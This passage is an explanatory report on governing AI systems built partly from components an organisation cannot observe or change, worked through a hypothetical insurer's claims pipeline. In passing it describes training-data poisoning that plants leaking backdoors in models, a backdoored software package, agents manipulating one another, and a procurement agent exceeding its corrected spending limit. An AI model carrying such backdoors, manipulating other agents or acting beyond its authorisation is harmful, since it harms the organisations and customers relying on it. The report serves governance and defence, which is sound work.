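# Governing AI Systems That Contain Ungoverned Components

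## What a mixed AI system is and what makes a component ungoverned

A mixed AI system is one in which the organisation responsible for the result governs some parts but not others. For example, an insurer might use software to settle car claims. The insurer writes the rule that approves a payment, but an outside company runs the model that estimates the damage from photographs. A customer who receives the wrong amount will complain to the insurer, whichever part caused the error.

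A component of a mixed AI system is any model, tool, agent, data source or service that helps produce the result. Developers combine components because a single model's knowledge stops at its training data, and it spends the same computation on an easy request as on a hard one. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) calls the alternative a compound AI system, meaning a set of distinct components, at least one of them an AI model, that complete a task together. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) compared compound systems with single models on object detection, question answering and mathematical reasoning. The compound systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the single models' accuracy, with up to 60% less delay and up to 71% lower cost. Much of the saving comes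 from handing work to a cheaper or more specialised component, which may well belong to someone else.

### Models, tools, agents and pipelines

A model call is a single exchange in which a program sends text, an image or other data to an AI model and the model returns an output. The model does nothing more until the next call, so somebody has to act on the output. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools produces a list of steps, and the user then opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email by hand.

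A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database search, a calculation or a payment order, that the surrounding software runs when the model's output contains a request for it.

An agent puts model calls and tools into a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report prepared for the Australian government by Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute. The agent plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. By their definition, a system without this loop is not an agent, however capable its model. Software called the harness runs the loop, turning the model's outputs into actions and feeding the results back in. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services.

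In a pipeline, ordinary code fixes the order of work, and the output of one component becomes the input of the next. Gravara and colleagues call this code the control logic. Their list of design patterns includes the guardrail, a filter that sits before or after a model and enforces rules independently of it. Engineers can audit and update a guardrail without changing the model, so they can also put one around a model they do not own.

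Without a common format, developers have to write separate code to connect each application to each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, provides a common format. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application in which the model works. It holds the full conversation, controls permissions and creates one client for each connection. A server offers tools and may run on the same machine or on a stranger's machine across the internet. In the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and required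 input format. The model selects a weather tool, the client sends the tool's name and the location "New York" to the server, and the server returns a temperature of 72°F, which goes back to the model.

The specification relies heavily on trust. A server's list of tools may change over time, and applications must treat a server's descriptions of how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), stated that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles and that developers should build consent and access controls into their applications. The 2026 version makes enforcement easier by including the tool's name in the header of requests sent over the web. A gateway (a checkpoint that can refuse or record calls) can therefore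 authorise a call without opening the message.

### Four powers over a component

Reid and colleagues define governance as the standing capabilities, controls and arrangements by which a person or organisation directs, constrains and oversees its agents and remains accountable for the outcomes. For a single component, the practical content of that definition comes down to four powers:

- **Observe:** see what the component receives, what it returns, and enough of the working in between to explain the result.
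- **Constrain:** limit the data that reaches the component and the effects that its output can have.
- **Change:** alter how the component behaves, or keep it as it is by holding a version fixed.
- **Stop:** end the component's operation.

An organisation governs a component when it holds all four powers over it. If it lacks even one, the component counts as ungoverned. This standard is strict, and plenty of reliable software fails it, so readers learn little from the label until they know which power is missing.

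A common example of an ungoverned component is a model that runs on a supplier's machines and that the customer reaches over the internet. The customer can log every input and output, restrict what it sends, decide which outputs to act on and stop using the model at any time, but it cannot change the model. The supplier decides when a new version replaces the old one, unless a contract sets other terms, and only the supplier can see how the model arrives at an answer.

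A customer using a third-party tool server is in much the same position, with the added risk that a server offering only harmless functions may later add a harmful one. The host can refuse to connect or allow only approved functions, but it cannot inspect the software that handles each request.

A downloaded open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its learned parameters, leaves a different gap. The organisation runs its own copy, so it can constrain the model, retrain it and switch it off. But it can still lack much of the power to observe, because it cannot read the parameters and tell what the model learned in training. Boisvert and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, showed that poisoning a small share of the training examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The backdoors survived later training and made the model leak confidential information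 with over 80% success.

The organisation can see and control the least when an agent belongs to another firm. The other firm sets the agent's instructions, permissions and memory, and the organisation sees only the messages. It can limit what its own side will accept or break off contact. But Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a binding commitment, or data has crossed to another company, the originating organisation cannot reverse this alone and has to rely on cooperation, dispute clauses or the courts.

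Another case is an employee who pastes company documents into an assistant that nobody approved. The employer has the right to forbid this and often the technical means to block it, but it can't use either until somebody finds the assistant.

Several of these cases depend on what "stop" means. When a customer stops calling a hosted model, the model keeps running for everybody else, and the supplier may still have the customer's data. Ending use is enough for most purposes, but not when the component can keep acting in the customer's name or holding the customer's data.

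### The claims pipeline

A hypothetical insurer shows how the powers divide within one system. A driver reports a collision and uploads a form, a repair estimate and some photographs. The document reader, a model that the insurer trained and runs, extracts the policy number, the date and the amount claimed. The damage-assessment model, which an outside supplier hosts, uses the photographs to list the damaged parts with a severity score for each. The repair-price tool, which a third party offers through its own MCP server, returns a price based on that list. The insurer's decision rule, a short piece of ordinary code, approves the claim if the policy is valid and the price is below a threshold. Otherwise, it sends the claim to a member of staff. Once the claim is approved, the payment service transfers the money.

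| Component | Who runs it | Observe | Constrain | Change | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Insurer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damage-assessment model | Outside supplier | Photographs in, scores out | Its inputs, and the use of its scores | No | Its use only |
| Repair-price tool | Third party | Parts list in, price out | Its inputs, and the use of its prices | No | Its use only |
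| Decision rule | Insurer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment service | Insurer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The damage-assessment model and the repair-price tool are the ungoverned components. The insurer cannot change either of them and sees only their inputs and outputs. Neither can move money. A component that the insurer fully governs makes the payment, which is the pipeline's main consequential action, meaning an action with effects outside the system. But the amount comes from the price tool, which relies on the supplier's list of damaged parts. The insurer therefore fully controls whether to pay but has much less insight into whether the amount is right.

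### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort whole deployments by a different measure, the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and has authority over the whole system. It trusts each agent because it knows where the agent came from. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under common rules. Each governs only its own agents, and trust depends on the shared framework, which may supply services such as common identities and logs. An "organisation" here can be as small as a team, so two divisions of one company may form a federated system. In open environments, no common framework exists and agents interact with unknown counterparties, so it is sensible to start by distrusting them.

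The classification uses the minimum because a rule protects an exchange only if it binds both sides. Suppose the insurer's agent keeps full logs, proves its identity and observes a spending limit, and then deals with an agent from the open web that nobody has bound to any rules. The insurer's rules still bind its own agent, but they don't give the insurer a record of what the other agent did or the name of anyone to hold responsible. In that exchange, the insurer can rely only on safeguards that apply to both agents. An average would hide this problem, because governing nine agents well does nothing to identify a tenth. Classifying deployments by the minimum leaves open whether the weakest part also limits how far anyone can govern the whole.

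Claims handling appears in all three tiers. Reid and colleagues use an internal claims pipeline as their example of singular governance. They place Allianz's Nemo, which resolves simple claims, under federated governance, alongside service agents for customers who have accepted the company's terms of use. A claims processor that takes documents from anyone, including some that an agent may have written, belongs to open environments. These systems do nearly the same work but differ in which parties may interact with them.

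The tiers do not correspond exactly to the four powers. When a vendor runs the model inside an organisation's agent, the framework counts the organisation and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent, so the system stays in the singular tier. A singular system can therefore contain a component that its operator cannot change or inspect. The insurer's pipeline is similar, since it has two ungoverned components but no agent from another firm.

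A deployment's tier can also change. Reid and colleagues caution that if a supplier or customer starts using an agent, an independently governed agent has joined the system, and failures of the higher tiers become possible. If the third party put an agent behind its price tool, the insurer's deployment would change tier without the insurer doing anything. Reid and colleagues write elsewhere that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, which conflicts somewhat with their caution, but the caution seems the better guide.

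### Four practices under strain

The same framework identifies four governance practices that become harder as agents interact. One is attribution, which means assigning responsibility for an outcome to the agents, people or organisations whose actions produced it. If the insurer overpays, the mistake may have started in the document reader, the severity score or the price, and the insurer has internal records for only the document reader. Other bad outcomes don't come from any single faulty step.

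Authorisation ensures that each agent acts with a mandate. Reid and colleagues illustrate how it fails with an invented procurement agent. Its owner sets a limit of $20,000, then corrects it to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another company, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

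Oversight keeps agents' activity visible to people who can interpret it and intervene. With more agents, there are more actions to review, and the reasoning behind a decision is spread across several logs. Reviewers who face a stream of approval requests tend to stop checking them properly. Evaluation establishes whether a system is fit for purpose at launch and afterwards. An organisation can assemble its own agents in a test environment, but it cannot copy another firm's agent into it. It can build a stand-in, but the quality of the test then depends on how accurately the organisation has guessed how the real agent works.

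Which of these practices fails depends on which power the organisation lacks. An organisation that cannot observe a component will struggle with attribution and oversight, and one that cannot constrain it will struggle with authorisation. If someone else can change the component, an evaluation can suddenly go out of date.

### What organisations had deployed by mid-2026

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents about current practice. They thank ten people for this and give no percentages, so their account is best read as informed testimony about a fast-changing market.

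Organisations used agents mainly in two ways. Internally, agents wrote code, did research and arranged schedules, where a person could review the output or a program could test it. With customers, organisations kept agents to narrow, high-volume jobs, such as turning submitted documents into structured data or answering queries from a handbook. Organisations had several agents but rarely connected them deliberately, and none was observed intentionally linking agents across multiple business functions through explicit protocols. The main exception was coding tools, some of which split a task among worker agents. A few customer-facing systems had a routing agent pass a query to a specialist agent, often with only one agent active at a time.

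On this evidence, the typical mixed system of 2026 looks much more like the claims pipeline than a crowd of negotiating agents. But agents were already coming into unplanned contact. Those working for different employees could interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Software suppliers were building agents into everyday office products, which gave non-technical staff access to them by default, and specialist firms sold agents as a service to organisations without the expertise to build their own. Consumers, who don't need approval from a risk department, had begun to send their own agents to companies' customer services.

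## Finding the components that nobody governs

An organisation cannot govern a component it does not know about, and components often arrive without anyone in charge deciding to add them. A software supplier may switch on an AI feature in an update, or an employee may connect an assistant to a shared folder. To find these components, security staff search network logs, lists of permissions, code, invoices and suppliers' notices. Each source misses some components, so searching only one produces a misleadingly short list.

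### Where to look

A company can start with the traffic that leaves its network. Staff compare the addresses that company devices contact with a list of known AI services, which shows them which services people use and how heavily. Encryption hides the content unless the company decrypts its employees' traffic. The method also misses personal phones on a mobile network and any service too new for the list. Private accounts on an approved chatbot are hard to spot too, because they connect to the same address as company accounts. This gap is large, since 67% of users reach AI services on corporate devices through non-corporate accounts, according to a finding by the telecoms company Verizon quoted in *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (National Law Review, 2026).

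Some components barely show up on the network. Akamai, which sells network security, warns of "silent browser extensions" that expose company data. Tool servers can be just as hard to see. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an analysis of 500 MCP servers by the security vendor Reco. Just over a quarter offered a network address. The rest ran on the user's own machine, where a network scan for servers would not find them.

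Staff can learn more about what a component can do from lists of access grants. When an employee clicks "allow" in a new app, the company's email or document system typically issues a token, usually under the OAuth standard. The token is a digital key that lets the app read or change data without a password. An administrator can list the tokens, the permissions attached to each and the person who approved it. Forgotten tokens are themselves a security risk. Security Point Break (2026) describes how attackers compromised Drift, a supplier's platform that connected to customers' Salesforce accounts, and stole tokens through that connection. The security company Zscaler suffered a data breach this way, although it said nobody had directly compromised its own infrastructure.

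A review of grants misses text that people paste in by hand, because pasting needs no token. It can also miss agents that employees build themselves. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts at companies expanding their use of agents. They found that agents usually run with the permissions of the employee who created them, so when an agent opens a file, an administrator may see only that the employee opened it.

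For software that the organisation writes itself, a dependency scanner reads the files in which developers declare the packages they use, then looks up the packages that those packages need. The second step can add many packages to the list. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects that together could make up a full AI system. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which led to 11,508 packages in all. Early in 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of one such package, LiteLLM, which stole cloud credentials. A company with an up-to-date scan could check within minutes whether it was running that release.

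A scanner finds only what somebody has declared. Cesarano and Monperrus point to links that no package file records, such as the one between a search index and the model that converted its documents into numbers. If a developer swaps that model, the search results get worse but no error appears. When a system uses a hosted model, the scanner finds the model's address in the code but no information about the model itself.

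Invoices and expense claims can reveal tools that never connect to the company's network, and they usually name the buyer. They don't reveal free accounts, open-source downloads or AI included in a larger software subscription. They also tend to appear after a tool is already in use, since people often try a tool before they pay for it.

All of these searches can miss AI features in software that the company already owns. The traffic goes to a familiar supplier and no new invoice arrives. Ofer Klein, Reco's chief executive, also warns in Muncaster's article that agents embedded in applications can operate through existing permissions. Somebody therefore has to read release notes, administrator settings and revised terms of service. This reveals the features that suppliers announce, but if a supplier replaces the model behind a feature without announcing it, the customer can detect the change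 only by testing the feature's behaviour over time.

Someone then has to merge the results, because the same assistant may appear as a web address in one list, an app name in another and a card payment in a third. Nearly everyone Elsayed and Jones interviewed agreed that a register of agents has to come first. It should record which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. One practitioner said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex."

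### How common unapproved AI is

Estimates of unapproved AI vary widely, largely because they measure different things. Reco used anonymised data from its own security platform to report in August 2026 that 80% of AI tools ran without oversight from the IT department. It also estimated that small and medium-sized firms had 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees. Muncaster describes the data as coming from large enterprises, so the basis of the estimate for smaller firms is unclear.

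*Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa by Veeam, which sells data backup and protection. In the survey, 70% said that automated AI workflows were handling sensitive data without full oversight, and 67% said that employees were creating workflows that IT could not fully track. Respondents could easily agree with these statements, since few managers could honestly claim full oversight of any part of their work.

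Surveys that ask employees about their own habits produce smaller numbers. Lenovo sponsored a survey of 6,000 full-time staff at organisations with at least 1,000 workers in 12 countries. More than 70% used AI every week, and up to a third did so without IT oversight, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. In Thomson Reuters' *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026), 27% of government professionals reported using tools that their organisation had not sanctioned. Reco's 80% is compatible with these figures, because a few approved tools may account for most of the use even if most of the tools counted are rarely used.

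The best official data measures how businesses manage AI's cyber risks, not how much unapproved AI they use. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* covered 2,112 businesses of all sizes. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of that group had any practices for managing the cyber risks. Unlike Reco and Veeam, the government has no product to sell, and its figures support the vendors' general point that controls lag behind adoption. They don't show how many hidden tools there are. The employee surveys are probably a safer guide to that, though people may under-report using tools their employer forbids.

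### The AI bill of materials

Once staff have found a component, they need a standard way to describe it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the parts in a piece of software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the current official baseline, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026 with partner agencies from more than a dozen countries. Its elements for each component include the producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

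CISA's list applies to AI software but adds no fields specific to AI. An AI bill of materials supplies them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance in May that sorts the fields into seven clusters:

- details of the document itself, such as its author and date
- the whole system, including how data flows between components and to outside services
- each model's producer, version, training, licence and known limitations
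- the datasets, with their origin and sensitivity
- the supporting software and hardware
- security controls
- measures of security and performance

SPDX and CycloneDX are the two dominant data formats, and CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format. SPDX 3.0 has dedicated profiles for AI and datasets, but Pepe and D'Amici (2026), in *AIGen*, found few practical tools that could produce compliant records automatically. Their tool gathers details from MLflow, a platform for managing models, and combines fixed search rules with language models to produce the record.

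The insurer's entry for its repair-price tool might look like this. The last two rows are additions to the G7 fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System name | Repair-price tool |
| System producer | The third party that runs the MCP server |
| System version | Unknown |
| System components | A parts catalogue from another company, which the tool's documentation mentions; others unknown |
| System data flow | List of damaged parts in, price out |
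| System data usage | Unknown whether the producer keeps the lists |
| Model name, version and hash | Unknown, including whether the tool uses a model |
| SBOM author and date | The insurer, 1 December 2026 |
| Permissions at the insurer | None: the tool cannot open claim files or order payments |
| Owner at the insurer | Head of claims technology |

The unknowns are useful information, and both sets of guidance tell authors to state them. CISA also wants authors to distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding. If the third party wrote this entry and kept its model secret, it would have to write "withheld", and the insurer would at least know that an answer existed. Even a cooperative customer of a closed model cannot fill in the hash. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests replacing the hash with a certificate in which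 the provider ties a model's name to a particular version of the service.

The row on permissions fills a gap left by the G7 group, which considered a field for how much a system decides on its own but omitted it, partly because countries may handle autonomy through other rules. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a separate record for agents that covers their tools, permissions, memory and the points where a human must approve an action. These details are often more useful for governance than the model's architecture because they determine how much damage an error can do.

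In practice, many AI bills of materials contain little about the AI. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated records for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They kept only models with more than 100 downloads and scored each record out of 100 by how many fields it filled. The average was 54, but this was raised by required fields such as the document's serial number, for which every record earned full marks. The fields on training data, limitations and ethics averaged about 20%, and only 211 models had a meaningful description. The score also doesn't measure whether the content of a field is true.

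### Suppliers' suppliers

The parts catalogue in the insurer's entry belongs to a company the insurer has no contract with. The repair-price tool sends it part numbers and gets prices back. If the catalogue company changes its data, the insurer's payments change too, and the insurer may never learn why.

Elsayed and Jones's interviewees worried about this most when the links in the chain were agents. One described a company's agent dealing with a third party's agent, which then reaches a fourth or fifth party through MCP without authorisation. Others feared that data would leak, or that one agent would manipulate another, too far down the chain for the first company to notice. Practitioners wanted dependency graphs, which map an application's direct connections and then the connections of those connections. Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives, and 76% rated audit trails of an agent's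 logic and sources as critical or highly critical. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Their ten interviews explain the mechanism well but cannot show how often such chains occur.

Drawing the graph is difficult because each company can usually see only its own suppliers. CISA says that an SBOM should cover indirect dependencies and may link to other companies' SBOMs, but the links work only if the reader has access to every document. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, observes that outside suppliers also tend to hide the layers beneath their service. It reports that 78% of workshop participants had only limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, though its survey had just 18 respondents, so the figure is an illustration rather than an estimate.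 In the UK government's much larger survey, only 15% of businesses reviewed the risks from even their immediate suppliers.

The insurer can read the price tool's documentation and ask its supplier for a list of subcontractors. Many suppliers publish lists of subcontractors that handle personal data, but a catalogue that receives only part numbers might not appear on them. For anything more, the insurer depends on what information rights, if any, its contract includes.

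### A sixth component in the claims pipeline

Suppose the insurer now reviews its access grants and finds an app that nobody in IT recognises. A claims handler gave it permission in March to read the shared folder of claim files. There is no invoice, because the handler uses the free version. The handler says it is an assistant that summarises long files and saves an hour a day.

The map of data flows now has three routes that the insurer had not drawn:

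| Data | From | To | On the old map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and repair estimate | Driver | Document reader | Yes |
| Photographs | Driver | Damage-assessment model | Yes |
| List of damaged parts | Damage-assessment model | Repair-price tool | Yes |
| Part numbers | Repair-price tool | Parts catalogue | No |
| Price | Repair-price tool | Decision rule | Yes |
| Claims that fail the rule | Decision rule | Claims handler | Yes |
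| Whole claim file | Shared folder | Unapproved assistant | No |
| Summary | Unapproved assistant | Claims handler | No |
| Approval | Claims handler | Payment service | Yes |

The assistant cannot approve or pay anything, but it influences the largest payments in the pipeline, at the step the insurer had counted as human judgement. The decision rule sends expensive claims to staff so that a person will examine them, and that person has been reading an outside model's summary. If the summary leaves out earlier damage to the car, the insurer may pay for that damage. Whole claim files, with names, addresses and perhaps injuries, have also been going to a company the insurer never vetted.

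Sharing the assistant would make the problem worse. A healthcare practitioner told Elsayed and Jones that an employee with access to patient records can create an agent and share it with a colleague without that access. The colleague can then obtain the records through the agent. The same could happen at the insurer if the handler shared the assistant with someone who is not allowed to see injury claims.

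The insurer can now revoke the token, which stops the assistant from opening the folder, but it cannot retrieve the files the assistant's provider already holds or stop the handler from pasting text into another tool at home.

### What an inventory leaves undone

Revoking the token restricts the assistant, which adding it to an inventory does not do. Similarly, the insurer has filled in every row of the entry for the repair-price tool and still cannot change the tool or see how it works. In *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026), Allan Friedman, a pioneer of software bills of materials, discusses why knowing the contents of software is only the beginning. The G7 group also considers an AI bill of materials insufficient by itself, and wants organisations to connect it to tools that scan for and manage vulnerabilities.

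Inventories also go out of date. CISA wants a new SBOM for every new version of a program, but it concedes that hosted software changes so often that a constant stream of documents could overwhelm both supplier and customer. Agents that choose their tools at run time make an inventory even harder to keep current, because the components can differ from one request to the next. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) concludes that a static document cannot fully capture software whose behaviour varies as it runs. Suppose the third party replaced the fixed code in its price tool with an agent that picks a parts catalogue for each request. The insurer could at best list the catalogues the agent is allowed to use. To learn which one the agent used for a particular claim, the insurer would need a record of that run.

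Elsayed and Jones propose that governance software should automatically generate each agent's description from data on the platforms where agents run, and keep updating it. That would shorten the delay, but only for platforms that somebody has already found and connected.

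## When the weakest component limits the whole system

Plexal and GCSCC call the AI supply chain "only as strong as its weakest and least visible link." The equivalent claim for a mixed system is that an organisation can govern the whole only as well as it governs the least governed component. If that were always true, the insurer would gain little from controlling its decision rule and payment service, because it can neither inspect nor change the repair-price tool.

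Whether the weakest component limits the whole system depends on how the components connect, whether anything checks the weak component's output, and which power over the system is at stake.

### The case for the claim

The best argument that the weakest component limits the whole system is that good components cannot correct information they have no way to check. Suppose the price tool returns $1,900 for a $900 repair, and the insurer's decision rule approves claims below $2,000. The rule approves the claim, and the payment service transfers the wrong amount. Better control of the payment service would not help, because it worked as intended.

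Such errors are also hard to notice. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of AI agents performed 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair, while the researchers deliberately damaged the messages between them. When part of a message was removed but the rest was still readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures produced no immediate warning. When a message at the same stage never arrived, every failure was apparent immediately. In one run, the agent responsible for verifying a message accepted it even though three fields of required evidence were missing. A wrong price is much more like a damaged message than a missing one.

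The argument is stronger when a system faces attackers, because they can choose which component to target. Someone who wants to steal from the insurer has no reason to attack a well-defended payment service if altering a parts catalogue will produce the same payment.

### Rules that apply the minimum

Computer security has had a formal version of the claim since 1977, when Kenneth Biba set out the low-water-mark rule. Every file and every process (a running program) has an integrity level, which expresses how far its owner trusts it to be free of corruption. When a process *s* reads a file *o*, its level becomes the lower of the two:

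i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

The process may then modify only files at or below its new level, so data can never move to a higher level. Suppose data passes from file A through several processes to file Z. After reading A, the first process is at A's level or lower, so it can write only to files at that level or lower. The same limit applies to each later process that reads one of those files. Z therefore cannot have a higher level than A, however trustworthy the processes in between were at the start.

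If the insurer followed this rule strictly, it could not pay any claim automatically. The decision rule would drop to the price tool's level as soon as it read a price, and could no longer write to a high-integrity list of payments. It would stay at the low level until someone restarted it, because levels only fall.

Biba's scheme includes a looser alternative, the ring policy. Lecture notes from Purdue University explain that under this policy any process can read any data and keep its integrity level, on the assumption that it handles its inputs correctly. The low-water-mark rule does not rely on that assumption, so it gives a stronger guarantee but restricts processes more. The choice between them depends on whether the decision rule can really check a price. Designers of AI agents face the same choice when they attach integrity labels to data.

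Safety standards by default hold every part to the level the whole system requires, rather than rating the system by its weakest part. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has three classes, from A, for software whose failure poses no unacceptable risk, to C, for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury. When a manufacturer divides a class C system into parts, each part inherits class C unless the manufacturer documents why a lower class is justified and how it keeps the parts separate.

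ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, has safety levels from A to D, with D the strictest. If parts with different levels sit together, developers must build all of them to the highest level unless they can show freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in one part cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. The standard also lets developers meet a level D requirement with two parts built to level B if the two are sufficiently independent.

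Under both standards, engineers must use the strictest class unless they have evidence that a lower one is enough. The insurer should likewise assume that a bad price can reach a payment until it can show otherwise. But it cannot rebuild someone else's price tool to a higher standard, so its only option is to separate the tool from the actions it could harm.

### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

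Economists study a related problem in which several people contribute to something they all share, such as a flood defence. They traditionally assumed that the contributions add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level everybody gets, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) applied these ideas to computer systems and illustrated them with a city's walls. If a wall's strength depends on all the builders' combined work, reliability depends on total effort. If its strength depends on its lowest point, reliability depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, reliability depends on the best shot. Many real systems combine these cases.

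In Varian's model, each party *i* chooses an effort *x* that costs it *c* per unit, and receives a value *v* if the system works. Its expected payoff is

P(F) × v − c × x

where P is the probability that the system works and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by trying harder than the party who tries least. Reliability therefore depends on the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. In the claims pipeline, that could easily be the company behind the price tool. A wrong price costs the insurer money, but it may cost the tool's owner only a complaint. In the total-effort case, the party with the highest ratio does all the work and the others rely on it.

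As more parties join a system, its reliability rises if it depends on total effort and falls if it depends on the weakest link. In the weakest-link case, reliability falls because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is expensive. Adding parties has no effect on a weakest-link system if they are all identical, so the decline comes from variation among suppliers. An insurer can avoid much of the decline by vetting each new supplier to the same standard.

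The claims pipeline contains all three patterns. Its automatic steps resemble a weakest link, because one wrong price makes the payment wrong. Auditing paid claims resembles total effort, because every extra hour of staff time finds more errors. Adding a second pricing tool would make pricing resemble a best shot, but only if the insurer could tell which price was right.

### Components in series and in parallel

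Reliability engineers use a different calculation, which shows that the popular saying is too optimistic about chains. Suppose the document reader, the damage-assessment model, the decision rule and the payment service each work correctly on 99% of claims, and the price tool on 80%. These numbers are invented. If every step must succeed and the failures are independent, the probability that the whole pipeline succeeds is

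0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 0.77

The price tool, the weakest component, limits the whole system's reliability to at most 0.80, and the small failure rates of the other components reduce it further. A chain can perform badly even without a weak component. If 23 components each work 99% of the time, all 23 succeed together less than 80% of the time.

The calculation also shows that improving the price tool would help most. Making the insurer's four good components perfect would raise the result only from 0.77 to 0.80, while making the price tool perfect would raise it to 0.96.

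The insurer cannot improve the price tool, but it can add another. Suppose a second tool is also right on 80% of claims, the two fail independently, and one correct price is enough. Both fail on 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of claims, so at least one works on 96%. The whole pipeline now succeeds with a probability of

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92

The system is now much more reliable than either price tool, so the weakest component no longer sets the limit.

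This result requires the insurer to recognise the correct price. That is easy if a broken tool returns nothing, because the insurer can use the other one. But if the tools return $900 and $1,900, the insurer learns only that at least one of them is wrong. It could have staff review every disagreement, but with these numbers that would be about a third of all claims.

Assuming that the tools fail independently is an even bigger problem. Suppose that when the first tool is wrong, the second is wrong half the time instead of a fifth of the time. Both then fail on 10% of claims, and the pipeline's reliability is about 0.86. If they always fail together, the second tool adds nothing and reliability falls back to 0.77.

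Two AI tools can easily fail together. Different suppliers may use the same underlying model, so an unusual part description that confuses one tool will probably confuse the other. The insurer cannot rule this out because its inventory lists the price tool's model as unknown. The tools may also use the same parts catalogue. Even if they had nothing else in common, both would receive their list of damaged parts from the damage-assessment model. If that model misses a bent axle, both tools will price the wrong repair.

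### Experiments with faulty agents

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested some of these ideas in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* by putting faulty agents into six systems with different structures. They compared the systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Two systems were linear, with each agent passing work to the next; two were flat, with agents exchanging messages as equals; and two were hierarchical, with one agent above others that worked together.

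The researchers made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors directly into its messages. Average performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems under the two methods, which cannot average to 5.5%. The ranking of the three structures is more dependable than the exact figures, since it was the same for both methods and both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

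Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of the hierarchical systems to the agent at the top, which saw several answers to the same sub-task and could reject a bad one. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only one writing the code or the solution. The experiment included just two systems for each structure, so it cannot easily separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of having a second answer.

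Zhou and colleagues tested a hierarchical system with a supervisor and a single worker, so the evidence had only one route to the final decision. Under communication faults, it completed 3.2% of tasks, about the same as their sequential system (3.3%). A third layout, which also sent the worker's evidence directly to the final decision, completed 53.0%. These percentages measure performance after a fault had occurred, often at the most damaging point, and do not estimate how often real systems fail.

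The second route helped only when the fault came after the routes split. If the message carrying the worker's evidence was lost after the split, the second route raised success by more than 66 percentage points. If the fault came earlier, the gain was below one point because both routes carried the same fault. The insurer's two price tools have this problem because they share one list of damaged parts. To guard against errors in that list, the insurer would have to create the second route earlier, for example by having another model examine the photographs.

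In the same study, switching to the layout with two routes rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to a different model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. Checking the evidence and fetching it again also worked well, as long as a clean source remained. In one set of 18 runs on the sequential system, this raised the number of successes from 0 to 18. When the fault also affected the newly fetched copies, the number stayed at 0.

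Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, examined agents that fail at random. Several agents discuss a question and vote, and in each round every agent has a probability *p* of giving a random answer. The researchers define resilience as

R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

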